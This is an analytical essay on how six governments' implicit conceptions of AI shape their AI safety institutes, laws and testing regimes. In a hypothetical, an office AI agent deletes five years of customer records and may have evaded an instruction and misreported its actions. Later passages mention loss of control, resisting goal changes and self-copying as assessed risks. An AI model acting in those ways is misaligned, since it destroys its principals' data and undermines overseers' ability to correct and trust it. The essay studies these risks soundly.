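# How governments' implicit theories of what AI is shaped their safety institutions

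## Four ideas of AI and what safety institutes do

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced AI or develops ways to test it. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan followed in February 2024 and South Korea later that year. The European Union gave comparable work to a new office that also enforces its AI law, and China has relied mainly on the departments that already supervise online services. All six governments speak of safe AI, but their bodies test different things at different times, and only some can compel companies to cooperate.

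Money, legal tradition and party politics explain part of this. But officials who draft an AI law or a test programme must also assume something about what AI is, and the assumption can settle questions that nobody debates aloud. Someone who takes AI for an office tool will look to the person using it when something goes wrong. Someone who takes it for a system that might act on its own will want to examine the system. Call such an assumption a conception of AI: what a government's texts and institutions assume AI to be, whether or not anyone states it. (Whether ideas of this kind cause institutions or merely accompany them is an old dispute in political science.)

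### The four conceptions

Four conceptions cover most of what the six governments have written about AI. The tool conception treats AI as something people use, with risks that come from how they use it, as with a power drill. The product conception treats AI as something a firm puts on the market, which must meet requirements before it gets there, as a lift or a toy must in Europe. The infrastructure conception treats AI as a base layer of the economy and society, comparable to the electricity grid, which the state must build and keep stable. The agent conception treats AI as something that may pursue goals and take actions nobody intended, so people have to discover its abilities and tendencies by experiment. The extreme case is loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

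These labels are an interpretation. No government applies them to itself, and none holds only one of them. Japan's 2025 AI law, available in English from Japanese Law Translation (2025), treats harm in a way that fits the tool conception, but its opening article describes AI in terms suited to infrastructure, as "a fundamental technology for the development of Japan's economy and society".

### Five signs in official texts

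Officials seldom say outright what they think AI is, so readers have to infer it from how a policy text defines AI, what unit it regulates, whom it holds responsible, which harm it puts first, and what it requires someone to test.

Governments differ widely in the unit of AI they regulate. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the terms of the EU's AI Act, which puts its main duties on whoever places a system or model on the market. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English from AGORA, cover services that generate text, images or other content for the public. South Korea's legislators singled out systems that can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas, including energy, drinking water and loan decisions (CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment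 of Trust*, 2025). In its 2023 white paper, the UK government chose the individual application, giving the example that a chatbot for an online clothing shop should not face the same rules as a similar program used in medical diagnosis.

The EU divides responsibility for an AI system between the provider, who develops or markets it, and the deployer, who uses it at work. Chinese officials made providers responsible "as the producers of online information content", roughly as a publisher is responsible for what it prints. Japan's law requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government measures. British officials conceded that the autonomy of AI systems can make responsibility hard to assign.

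The harm a document lists first is a weaker clue to its government's idea of AI, though drafters seldom choose it at random. Japan's legislators listed crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, which are all things people do with AI. China's list starts with socialist values and content that incites subversion. The EU Act's definition of a "serious incident" begins with death and injury, followed by disruption of critical infrastructure. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its reply to the consultation on the white paper, lists "autonomy risks" beside societal harms and misuse, a term that makes sense only if a system might act on its own.

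Testing also serves different purposes. An EU conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. Chinese officials require a security assessment of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". J-AISI, the Japanese institute, has published a guide to red teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose to find its weak points. The UK institute (UK AISI) has a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity", as quoted in OECD's *AI Safety Institutes*. This mission fits best with the agent conception, because a government would not need a laboratory to guard against surprise if the maker's specifications fully described the system.

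The signs do not deserve equal weight. Governments can copy definitions from one another for free, whereas a testing laboratory needs staff and a budget. Legal force matters too. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares eight jurisdictions and scores legal force separately, since a company can ignore advice without penalty but not a law with the same content.

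### The official definitions side by side

A 2021 US statute says that AI works "for a given set of human-defined objectives" (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. § 9401*). The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies whose definitions other governments borrow, had already used the same phrase. In 2023 its members replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives", and OECD's *What is AI?* shows the revision word by word.

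| Text | Key words | Whose goals the system serves |
|---|---|---|
| US statute, 2021 | "human-defined objectives" | Those that people set |
| OECD, before 2023 | "human-defined objectives" | Those that people set |
| OECD, since 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Possibly goals nobody wrote down, though a human stands at their origin |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Open in the definition; the provider's "intended purpose" elsewhere |
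| Japan's AI act, 2025 | "to substitute intellectual abilities for human cognition, inference and judgement" | The definition mentions no goals; purposes belong to developers and users |
| South Korea's framework act, 2025 | "for a given objective" | Those that someone gives it, without a word on who |
| China's generative AI measures, 2023 | "the ability to generate content" | The definition mentions no goals; the provider answers for the output |
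| UK white paper, 2023 | "without the express intent or ongoing control of a human" | In some decisions, perhaps nobody's |

The OECD change was deliberate, according to Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation*. The OECD explains that modern systems get their objectives in different ways, depending on how developers build them. A programmer may write an objective directly into the code or leave it implicit in a rule. For example, a driving program that stops at red lights has no line of code about avoiding accidents, although that was its designer's aim. A language model picks up its objective from training data, and the engineer may not know what objectives the data contain. Some systems learn what users want only during use.

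This is to a degree a step towards the agent conception, since the OECD allows for unknown goals. But in the same explanation, the OECD maintains that a human always stands at the start of the chain, even where a system develops sub-objectives of its own, and that humans are ultimately responsible for harm.

EU legislators adopted the revised wording almost unchanged and added, in Recital 12 of the Act, that autonomy means "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documents, and its "performance" as its ability to achieve that purpose. On this reading, the Act holds the product conception, because it judges a system by whether it does what its provider planned, although the definition of AI alone could suggest the agent conception.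 The Act also has a category of "systemic risk" for the most capable general-purpose models, where the concern is what a model can do, whatever its provider planned.

The older American wording does not support strong conclusions either. The statute covers a system that "can" make predictions or decisions for human-defined objectives, so a system that can do this still counts as AI even if it also drifts towards a goal nobody chose. The statute does not mention such drift. President Trump's Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 adopted the definition unchanged, and his September 2026 order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" in federal documents keeps it until Congress acts, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*.

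The Asian texts also need care because the English versions are translations. The "given" in South Korea's "given objective" may suggest more in English than the drafters intended. Japan's law defines a technology rather than a system, so it hardly raises the question of a system's goals. Where it mentions wrong purposes, they are those of the people who develop or use AI. The Chinese measures define only generative AI, so they are good evidence of how officials see chatbots and image generators but not of how they see robots or power-grid software.

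The British text is unusual because its definition leans towards the agent conception of AI, while its rules lean towards the tool conception. Instead of giving a rigid legal definition, it describes two characteristics, "adaptivity", which makes a system's reasoning hard to explain, and "autonomy". It warns that the two together can make outputs difficult to predict or control. But a few paragraphs later, a heading calls for regulating the use of AI and not the technology, and the rules that follow are left to existing regulators in each sector.

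### One accident under four conceptions

Suppose a firm gives an AI agent access to its computers. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that can run commands and operate software with little supervision. Calling it an agent does not imply that any particular conception of AI is right. An employee tells the agent to free up storage space. It deletes five years of customer records, and the backups turn out to be unusable.

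Under the tool conception, the firm is responsible for the loss because it gave a powerful tool too much access and too vague an instruction. The state responds afterwards, by applying ordinary contract and personal data law or by advising other firms. Japan's act provides for this kind of response, in which the government studies cases where AI has infringed people's rights and then gives guidance. Before the accident, the firm might have checked that the agent did its job and that outsiders could not misuse it, but no public body would have needed to check.

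Under the product conception, responsibility depends on what the maker promised. If the sales material offered the agent for managing storage, the deletion looks like a defect, and the provider must explain it. If the firm ignored the instructions, much of the blame moves to the firm, although the EU Act also recognises "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The state intervenes before the sale through conformity assessments, but these apply only to high-risk systems, and a general office assistant may well not be one. It intervenes again after a serious incident, which includes serious harm to property, but lawyers could dispute whether customer records are property. It might be easier to classify the deletion as a serious incident because it breached data protection rules. The tests would have measured the agent against its intended purpose, and deleting old files is quite close to that purpose.

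Under the infrastructure conception, whether a failure is a public matter depends on its scale. If one retailer loses its records, the harm is private, but the same failure at a water utility, or at a thousand firms that rent the same agent, is a public problem, and whoever runs the service is responsible for keeping it running. The state is involved from the start. Chinese providers of public services that can influence opinion go through a security assessment and register with the authorities (*bei'an*). Inspectors may later require them to explain their training data and algorithms. The tests cover content, data and stability. However, the 2023 measures exclude organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they would not cover an agent that the firm built for its own staff.

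Under the agent conception, the deletion is evidence about the model. It raises the questions of whether the agent got around an instruction to leave the records alone, whether its report to the employee matches the logs, and whether it would do the same with access to the backups. The developer is responsible for having released the model without answering these questions, and the state wants them answered before release. A suitable evaluation, meaning a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do, would put the agent in a mock company network where the quickest way to finish the task is to use forbidden files, and count how often it does so. However, testers can build only so many mock networks, and good behaviour in all of them does not guarantee good behaviour in a real one.

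All four accounts can be true of the same accident, but they differ on who has a duty to check for risks beforehand. The tool conception differs most from the others because it leaves this checking to the user, who usually knows least about the model.

### Institutes and regulators

AI safety institutes can generally only ask a company to hand over information, correct a fault or withdraw a system, while a regulator can order it to. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a study of the British, American and Japanese institutes by the think tank IAPS, describes them as technical government institutions with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their main work is evaluations, but they also do research, write guidelines and cooperate with industry and with one another. Critics object that they specialise too narrowly, duplicate existing standards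 bodies and are too close to the companies they test.

The host agencies and dates below come mostly from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 survey by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank.

| Government | Body and date | Host agency | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | UK AISI, November 2023, out of a taskforce of that spring; AI Security Institute since February 2025 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None; access is voluntary |
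| United States | US AI Safety Institute, November 2023; CAISI from June 2025; CAISSI by November 2026 | Commerce Department, originally within its standards agency NIST | None; access is voluntary |
| European Union | AI Office, 2024 | European Commission, digital department (DG Connect) | Can request information and apply sanctions |
| Japan | J-AISI, February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None |
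| South Korea | Korea AISI, November 2024; statutory basis since January 2026 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | None of its own |
| China | Cyberspace Administration and six other departments, under measures in force since August 2023 | Central government | Security assessment, filing, inspection, suspension of a service |

China's row differs from the rest because the 2023 measures name no safety institute and the powers belong to ordinary departments. The American row is the least settled. In June 2026, the president asked companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to frontier models, those at or near the highest level of ability, before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The testing framework that followed is voluntary, and the White House finalised it in August without publishing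 it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By November, staff at the centre were also answering informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

The EU AI Office's place in the table is disputed. CFG argued in 2024 that the office is not a safety institute. The Commission added a safety institute's duties afterwards, on top of the office's work on the AI Act, and more than a hundred days after its launch its safety unit still had no head. UK AISI had published its first progress report after 81 days. The AI Office was slower, but slow hiring is easier to fix than a lack of legal power. The voluntary institutes lack that power and rely on their reputation to make up for it. Some companies told CFG that they worked with UK AISI because it did the best work.

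The office has a stronger evaluation mandate than the others. An evaluation mandate is the authority to test, and it covers what a body may test, when, and whether developers may refuse. The depth of access matters as much as the right to it. The OECD article distinguishes between access to a finished model and access to the version before its final tuning, and between testing from outside and testing with a view of the internals. The finished model is enough to check whether a tool works properly for its users. A body that suspects the model has tendencies its developer has not noticed, or has trained it not to show, also needs the earlier version and the internals. Without legal power, it gets them only if the developer agrees.

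## Japan: AI as a tool

Japan's safety institute, J-AISI, has no legal power over companies. Japanese officials defend this arrangement by arguing that the country needs AI to make up for a shortage of workers. They also argue that most of the harm AI does, such as fraud, leaks and faulty output, is familiar and covered by existing laws, and that the government can rewrite guidance within months, while a statute may be out of date soon after it takes effect. Of the four conceptions of AI, the tool conception fits this argument best, though that is an interpretation of official texts. By 2026, politicians in the governing party were disputing parts of the argument.

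The case rests on population figures that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries, presented in a July 2026 lecture, *ＡＩ政策の現状* ("The current state of AI policy"). The office put the loss of working-age people outside Tokyo at about a fifth, or some 15 million, over 30 years. It also cited an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save 17.2% of working hours, equivalent to about 12 million workers.

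That estimate assumes that people use the machines, and so far most Japanese people do not. In 2024, 27% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, against 81% in China and 70% in the United States, according to surveys compared in *AISIへの期待* ("Expectations of AISI"), a set of Cabinet Office slides (Saito, 2026). Take-up is only 8.9% in medicine and care and 12.4% in logistics and transport, according to 日本時事新聞's report on a government panel, *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026). Officials who start from such numbers worry at least as much about too little AI as about too much. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), the first national plan under Japan's AI law, urges people of all ages to "try it out first".

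### Real social risks and AGI risks

Japanese policy writers defend light rules by separating real social risks from the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future AI with abilities as broad as a person's. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, part of a series by Japanese scholars published by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains the distinction. Real social risks arise when people use a technology in ways that conflict with shared norms, such as safety and human rights. Every new technology brings them, and they become visible as it spreads, so a government can respond to harms it has observed. AGI risks are specific to AI and centre on the fear that today's AI will develop into something that threatens humanity's survival. A society that takes them seriously may want strict rules before anyone builds AGI.

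According to CSIS, Japanese people worry less about AGI than Western publics do. Researchers in Japan trace this to religious background and to how popular culture portrays people and machines, and they think it explains why almost nobody proposes strict advance rules for all sectors. But national character is a loose explanation, and it fits badly with how quickly Japanese politicians changed their minds in 2026. CSIS's legal explanation, that precautionary rules are hard to enact in Japan and rigid once enacted, has better support. The governing Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) describes the same habit, with legislators starting work only after a serious accident or harm.

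The distinction allows binding rules in particular sectors. Ministries review existing regulations where a malfunction could harm someone, as in finance, medicine or driving. In 2020, new safety rules permitted unmanned vehicles on public roads.

The Japanese position is weakest on harm from a system that nobody misuses and that is nowhere near AGI, such as the office agent that deleted five years of customer records. A defender could count the deletion as a real social risk, a malfunction like any other, and leave it to contract law, but this works only if harms appear early and on a small scale, while people can still learn from them. If thousands of firms run the same model, the first visible failure may already be large.

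### From principles to a promotion law

In 2017, six years before the first safety institutes, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published draft guidelines for AI research and development, meant for international discussion. One principle, controllability, asked developers to pay attention to whether people could control the systems they built, which is a concern of the agent conception. However, the draft was not binding, and no public body was responsible for testing controllability.

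In 2019 the emphasis shifted to the people around the system. The ministry issued guidelines on the use of AI, and the Cabinet Office issued the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, which the government still cites in its current plans. In 2022 the industry ministry, METI, settled on an approach in which the government publishes non-binding guidance, known as soft law, and businesses govern themselves.

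The release of ChatGPT led Japan to set up a new advisory council in May 2023, but the country kept its existing method. At the council's request, the two ministries merged their existing guidelines and published the result in April 2024 as the *AI Guidelines for Business*. The guidelines assign duties to three groups. Developers look after training data and test their models. Providers, who build a model into a service, tell customers about its limits. Business users use the service as the provider intended, much as a factory follows the manual for a machine. The guidelines set no penalties for failing to meet these duties.

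In February 2024, a team from the governing party outlined a stricter bill that would have required companies with advanced AI systems to notify the government and report to it. CSIS attributes the proposal less to any danger inside Japan than to fear that the country would be criticized for inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble in the world. The bill that the cabinet sent to parliament a year later contained neither requirement.

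Parliament passed that bill, now usually called the AI Promotion Act, on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Cabinet Office's page on the law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, gives two reasons for it: Japan lags in developing and using AI, and many people are anxious about the risks. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, classes the Act as a "fundamental law". Such laws set out principles and divide tasks within government, and leave detailed rules for private actors to other instruments.

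The Act creates a headquarters made up of the whole cabinet and chaired by the prime minister. Businesses must make reasonable efforts to cooperate, a common type of duty in Japanese law that is not enforceable. The Act also asks citizens to learn more about AI. It sets no fines, either for ignoring the Act or for misusing AI.

In practice the government works mainly through Articles 13 and 16. Article 13 is the basis for official guidelines that follow international norms. Article 16 covers studying cases where people's rights were infringed, giving guidance in response, and asking businesses for information. Japanese news outlets expect that the government could also publish the names of firms behind serious infringements. FPF thinks this could deter companies in a business culture that values reputation, though the Act was too new for anyone to know.

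In the December 2025 plan, officials listed the risks of misjudgements and hallucinations, discrimination, crime, excessive dependence, privacy and copyright infringements, environmental burdens, disinformation, and cyberattacks, but nothing corresponding to loss of control. They described AI agents as able to "autonomously execute business operations", but wanted to introduce them into long-term care, logistics and public transport, among other fields. The plan also treats AI as more than a tool, describing it as "intellectual and execution infrastructure" and promising data centres and a stable power supply.

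### An institute that writes guides

J-AISI seems to be an institute for people who want to use AI carefully. Its secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and 12 ministries and agencies and five research and technical bodies take part in its work. In its July 2026 overview, J-AISI defines its role as supporting public and private efforts to promote safe use (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). Its director, Murakami (2026), writes in *AISIの活動紹介* ("Introduction to AISI's activities") that its purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The British institute's mission, by contrast, is to minimise surprise.

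Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) mostly produces manuals. It has issued guides to evaluation and red teaming, and handbooks on data quality, responding to AI incidents, and appointing a chief AI officer. According to its activity report *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*, in the 2025 fiscal year it extended the evaluation guide to multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. It also tried out its red-teaming method on a prototype and added the detailed steps to the guide. It released a testing tool and datasets as open-source software, which companies can use voluntarily.

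In *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), an April paper on strengthening J-AISI, the Cabinet Office admitted that the institute wrote only guides for companies because it lacked the people and money to build its own evaluation tools or run evaluations. This is a simpler explanation for the institute's focus on guides than the conception of AI as a tool. The National Institute of Informatics made the datasets that J-AISI shared with other countries, and NEC and other contractors built its automatic test for harmful output. J-AISI did not check models for backdoors, deliberate malfunction or attempts to steer people's opinions. It had 31 staff, some of whom also held posts elsewhere, against about 200 in Britain. METI had reached much the same conclusion in January in its plan for rebuilding the institute, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026).

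Lack of money is only a partial explanation, because governments decide what to fund. J-AISI's supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 was ¥380 million. A year later, the government put more than ¥400 billion into AI measures in a single economic package, most of it for purposes other than testing.

The institute's funding has since grown quickly. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 provided ¥8.8 billion to strengthen it, and in December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered ministers to aim for 200 staff, on the British model. The Cabinet Office's timetable is for 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, with no date for 200. Other ministries were to lend 13 officials.

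The tests planned in the roadmap still mostly cover misuse, such as whether a model helps people make chemical or biological weapons, produce deepfakes or infringe copyright. A larger budget can therefore pay for more testing without changing the government's idea of what AI is. But officials also want J-AISI to evaluate agents and robots in areas where failure would do great damage, and to collect cases from fields such as power grids. The roadmap's timeline, which ends in fiscal 2028, also includes the deployment of AGI, which seems inconsistent with a policy that had set AGI risks aside.

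### Agents in Japanese guidance

Official language about agents changed within months. In May 2026 the Liberal Democratic Party wrote that AI was shifting "from a mere tool to an actor that carries out tasks". In June a government draft said AI was becoming an entity able to drive decisions and their execution in organisations, according to a *Japan Times* report that Hiru News reposted. The cabinet adopted the final version, the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), on 14 July, less than seven months after the first plan.

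The government's proposed measures have changed less than its language about AI. In its one-page summary, *第Ⅱ期人工知能基本計画（案）（概要）*, the Cabinet Office calls for the active use of agents while people keep responsibility for decisions. J-AISI is to write a guideline on evaluating the safety of agents and supply a checking tool. Under the 2025 plan, ministries were already to consider who should be liable when AI causes an accident, and to study an economy in which agents trade with one another. The party went further and asked for a review of rules on identity checks, responsibility and taxation that were written on the assumption that there is a human on each side of a transaction.

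Much of the alarm concerned what attackers could do with agents. The party cited Claude Mythos, a model that could find large numbers of unknown software vulnerabilities by itself. Its developer, the American company Anthropic, withheld it from general release in April 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) names Mythos as part of the background to the July plan, which calls for cooperation with foreign agencies and AI companies against cyberattacks. An agent used by a criminal is still a tool, though a powerful one, so on this interpretation the view of AI as a tool could account for much of what caused the alarm.

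### Guidance and foreign developers

Critics object that Japanese guidance cannot bind the foreign companies that build the most capable models. CSIS concedes that soft law reduces only unintended risks, mainly at large companies. Guidelines often do not reach small firms, and malicious actors ignore them. Soft law may work in Japan because most businesses there accept it as part of their relations with government, but a developer in California has no such relations to protect. The problem also affects Japanese products because, as the Liberal Democratic Party points out, Japan's strategy is to build specialised applications and robots, whose safety depends on the underlying models.

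Defenders can reply that requests do work. After a foreign company's video generator produced content resembling famous Japanese works, requests from the government or the party led foreign operators to make some improvements. Rights holders can also sue under existing law, though few have. In October 2025, J-AISI signed an agreement with Anthropic to share information, develop tests and exchange views. MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) reports that the government hopes to depend less on any single supplier or country in the longer run.

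The video case supports the reply only in part. Anyone can recognise a copied cartoon character, so the government knew what to ask for, and the companies knew the public was watching. But officials cannot ask a company to fix a backdoor or a hidden tendency that they have not found. The main terms of the Anthropic agreement, as the Cabinet Office lists them, do not include access to models before release.

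The Act leaves room for stronger powers, since it obliges the government to take any legislative measures its AI policy needs. In May the Liberal Democratic Party asked the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for companies that refuse Article 16 requests in bad faith, so that the government would not have less information in an emergency than its counterparts in the United States, Europe or China. The party also revived the 2024 idea of reporting duties, applying it to operators whose AI is especially important as social infrastructure.

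The government then moved in the same direction. On 10 July Takaichi promised to review the Act so that the state could evaluate high-performance AI, according to the meeting record from the Prime Minister's Office, *人工知能戦略本部* (2026). In late October an expert panel discussed the revision and planned a working group on it. On 27 November the news site Nippon.com reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) that the revision would introduce fines or other sanctions.

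If the drafters keep to the party's May proposal, the penalties will apply to companies that withhold information. That would end the purely voluntary system, but it would not require approval before sale, which the EU requires for some products. It would also fall short of what Takaichi asked for in July, because a company could answer every question truthfully without giving J-AISI a model to test.

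## The European Union: AI as a product

The EU goes further than Japan, which is planning penalties, by requiring the makers of certain AI systems to show that a system meets legal requirements before they sell it. The product conception fits the EU best of the four conceptions of AI. Like the other labels, this one is an interpretation, but it is easy to apply because the AI Act takes its structure from the laws on toys, lifts and other goods. It does not capture everything, since the Act also describes AI as "a tool for people", and its code of practice, which experts wrote in 2025, includes the risk that people lose control of a model.

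### One rule for one market

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) first justifies regulation on trade grounds. Its opening recitals argue that AI systems cross borders easily, that some member states were already considering national rules, and that diverging rules would break up the single market. The Act relies mainly on Article 114 of the EU treaty, which allows the EU to align national laws so that goods and services can move freely. A company that meets the common requirements may sell throughout the EU, and member states may not add restrictions unless the Act allows it.

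This legal basis partly explains why the EU treats AI as a product, even if its legislators had no theory of AI. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it to, and its power over the internal market is among its broadest. Legislators who use that power have to describe AI as something that people trade.

EU legislators took their method from the New Legislative Framework, a group of laws behind the EU's rules for many manufactured goods. Legislators set general requirements, such as that a toy must not choke a child, and European standards bodies turn these into technical specifications. The law presumes that a maker who follows the standards has met the requirements. The maker then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, and national inspectors can remove faulty products from sale. Officials do not have to approve every toy, and companies and inspectors already know the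 procedure. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators elsewhere mostly issued ethics guidelines and other non-binding advice.

### A hiring tool, step by step

Suppose a software firm makes a program that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The firm, which the Act calls the provider, has to work out whether the program is high-risk. An annex to the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment. A provider can claim an exception for a program that does only a narrow task, such as converting CVs into one file format, but never for a program that profiles people. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a decision, even when a human makes the final choice (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). The Commission gives the example of a system that decides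 which candidates to refer to employers.

The firm then starts a risk management process, which runs for as long as the program is in use. Staff list the harms the program could do to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether employers use it as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways. For a hiring tool, the obvious harm is discrimination. They change the design to reduce the risks, test the program against measures they chose beforehand, and tell employers about any risk that remains. They also check that the training data suit the program's purpose.

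All this goes into a technical file that describes how the program works, how the firm trained and tested it, and how a person can oversee it. The program must keep logs, and its instructions must state its accuracy and limits.

Next, the maker of a hiring tool carries out its own conformity assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the digital omnibus, notes that among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as face recognition can currently require an outside assessor. Once the firm is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, enters the program in an EU database and attaches the CE mark. The mark means that the maker vouches for the program, whether or not an official has looked at it.

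After the sale, the firm collects data on how the program performs in real offices and reports serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Employers must have a competent person oversee the program and must tell applicants that they use it. A national authority can demand the technical file, order changes or take the program off the market. If one company group made both the program and the general-purpose model inside it, the AI Office in Brussels supervises the program instead.

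### The timetable after the omnibus

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies to the hiring firm yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready in time. In July 2026 legislators postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses such as hiring, and by a year for AI inside regulated products.

| Date | What starts to apply |
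|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers; transparency duties, such as labelling certain AI output |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including hiring |
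| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as toys and lifts |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The delay will have effects after it ends, because the rules mostly exempt systems that are already on sale. If the firm lawfully sells a single copy of its hiring program before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that version afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. This rule makes sense for a lift, which stays much the same for decades, but software makers update their products constantly, so regulators will have to decide which updates count as significant.

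### Can a safety law protect rights?

Legal scholars doubted early on that product law could protect people from discrimination. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius expected that the Commission's first draft would leave many of the real decisions to private standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. They also objected that most providers would check their own compliance, that the people affected had no right to complain, and that uniform EU rules might block stricter national ones. In *The EU AI Act: Between the Rock of Product Safety and the Hard Place of Fundamental Rights* (2025), Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit argue that legislators combined product safety law with fundamental rights law, and that the two do not fit together easily.

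Engineers can load a lift cable until it breaks and set the limit well below that point, but they cannot use such a test to decide how far a hiring program may rank older applicants below younger ones. A court will ask whether the employer had a good reason for the difference in that particular case. Bias is also less likely to draw complaints than a physical defect. A parent who buys a dangerous toy will complain, but an employer may never notice that a hiring program is biased, and rejected applicants do not see how it ranked them.

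Legislators dealt with some of these objections before they passed the Act. Anyone can now complain to a market surveillance authority. Some organisations, mainly public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. An ordinary private employer with a hiring tool is exempt. Equality bodies can obtain a provider's documents, but since the omnibus they must request them through the market surveillance authority.

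Defenders can also reply that product law was meant to work alongside other laws. The Act leaves data protection and labour law in place, and a clause in *Article 2* (AI Act Explorer) lets member states protect workers more strongly. For hiring, this largely answers the worry about stricter national laws. A rejected applicant can still sue for discrimination, and the technical file might help. Where legislators thought no safety measure would be enough, they banned the practice.

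The people who write the standards still face the difficulty of measuring discrimination. Delays in the standards were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. This fits the critics' view that much of the real work is in writing the standards, though standards often run late for ordinary reasons.

### Models without an intended purpose

The hiring firm bases everything it does on the program's intended purpose. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no single purpose. Its developer may not know that a customer has built a hiring tool on it, and the customer cannot inspect the training data. If only the final seller had duties, it would have to vouch for a component it could not examine. If the developer had all the high-risk duties, it would have to assess every possible use.

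The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before most people had used a general-purpose model. The member states agreed their position on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A year later, negotiators settled on a separate chapter for general-purpose models. It requires developers to document their models, pass information to the companies that build on them, and adopt a policy on copyright.

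Developers of the most capable models have further duties because these models carry systemic risk, meaning that harm from one may spread through the many products built on it. Legislators could not identify these models by purpose, so they relied on the amount of computation used in training. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion) is as capable as the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold.

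Computation is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it without testing the model. But it doesn't measure what the model can do, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computation. The presumption is therefore better for deciding which developers to question than for judging how dangerous a model is.

Developers above the line must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The hiring firm tests whether a program does its job safely, but these developers have to find out what their models can do, as under the agent conception.

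### Loss of control in a product law

Legislators had already allowed for this question in the recitals, which note that an AI system's objectives "may be different from the intended purpose" in a given context. The recitals also list models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible systemic risks. The details came in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted over nine months and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. According to the chairs' statement on AI Act Explorer, the code's safety and security chapter is meant for the most advanced models on the EU market, which at the time included OpenAI's o3.

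CSET explains that signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The first three fit the tool conception fairly well, since somebody could use a model to make a weapon, break into a network or deceive voters. Loss of control can happen without anyone misusing the model, so the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) has developers examine a model's tendencies, such as resisting changes to its goals, as well as its abilities.

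For each risk, a developer estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. They also report whether they have used the model to develop or oversee other models.

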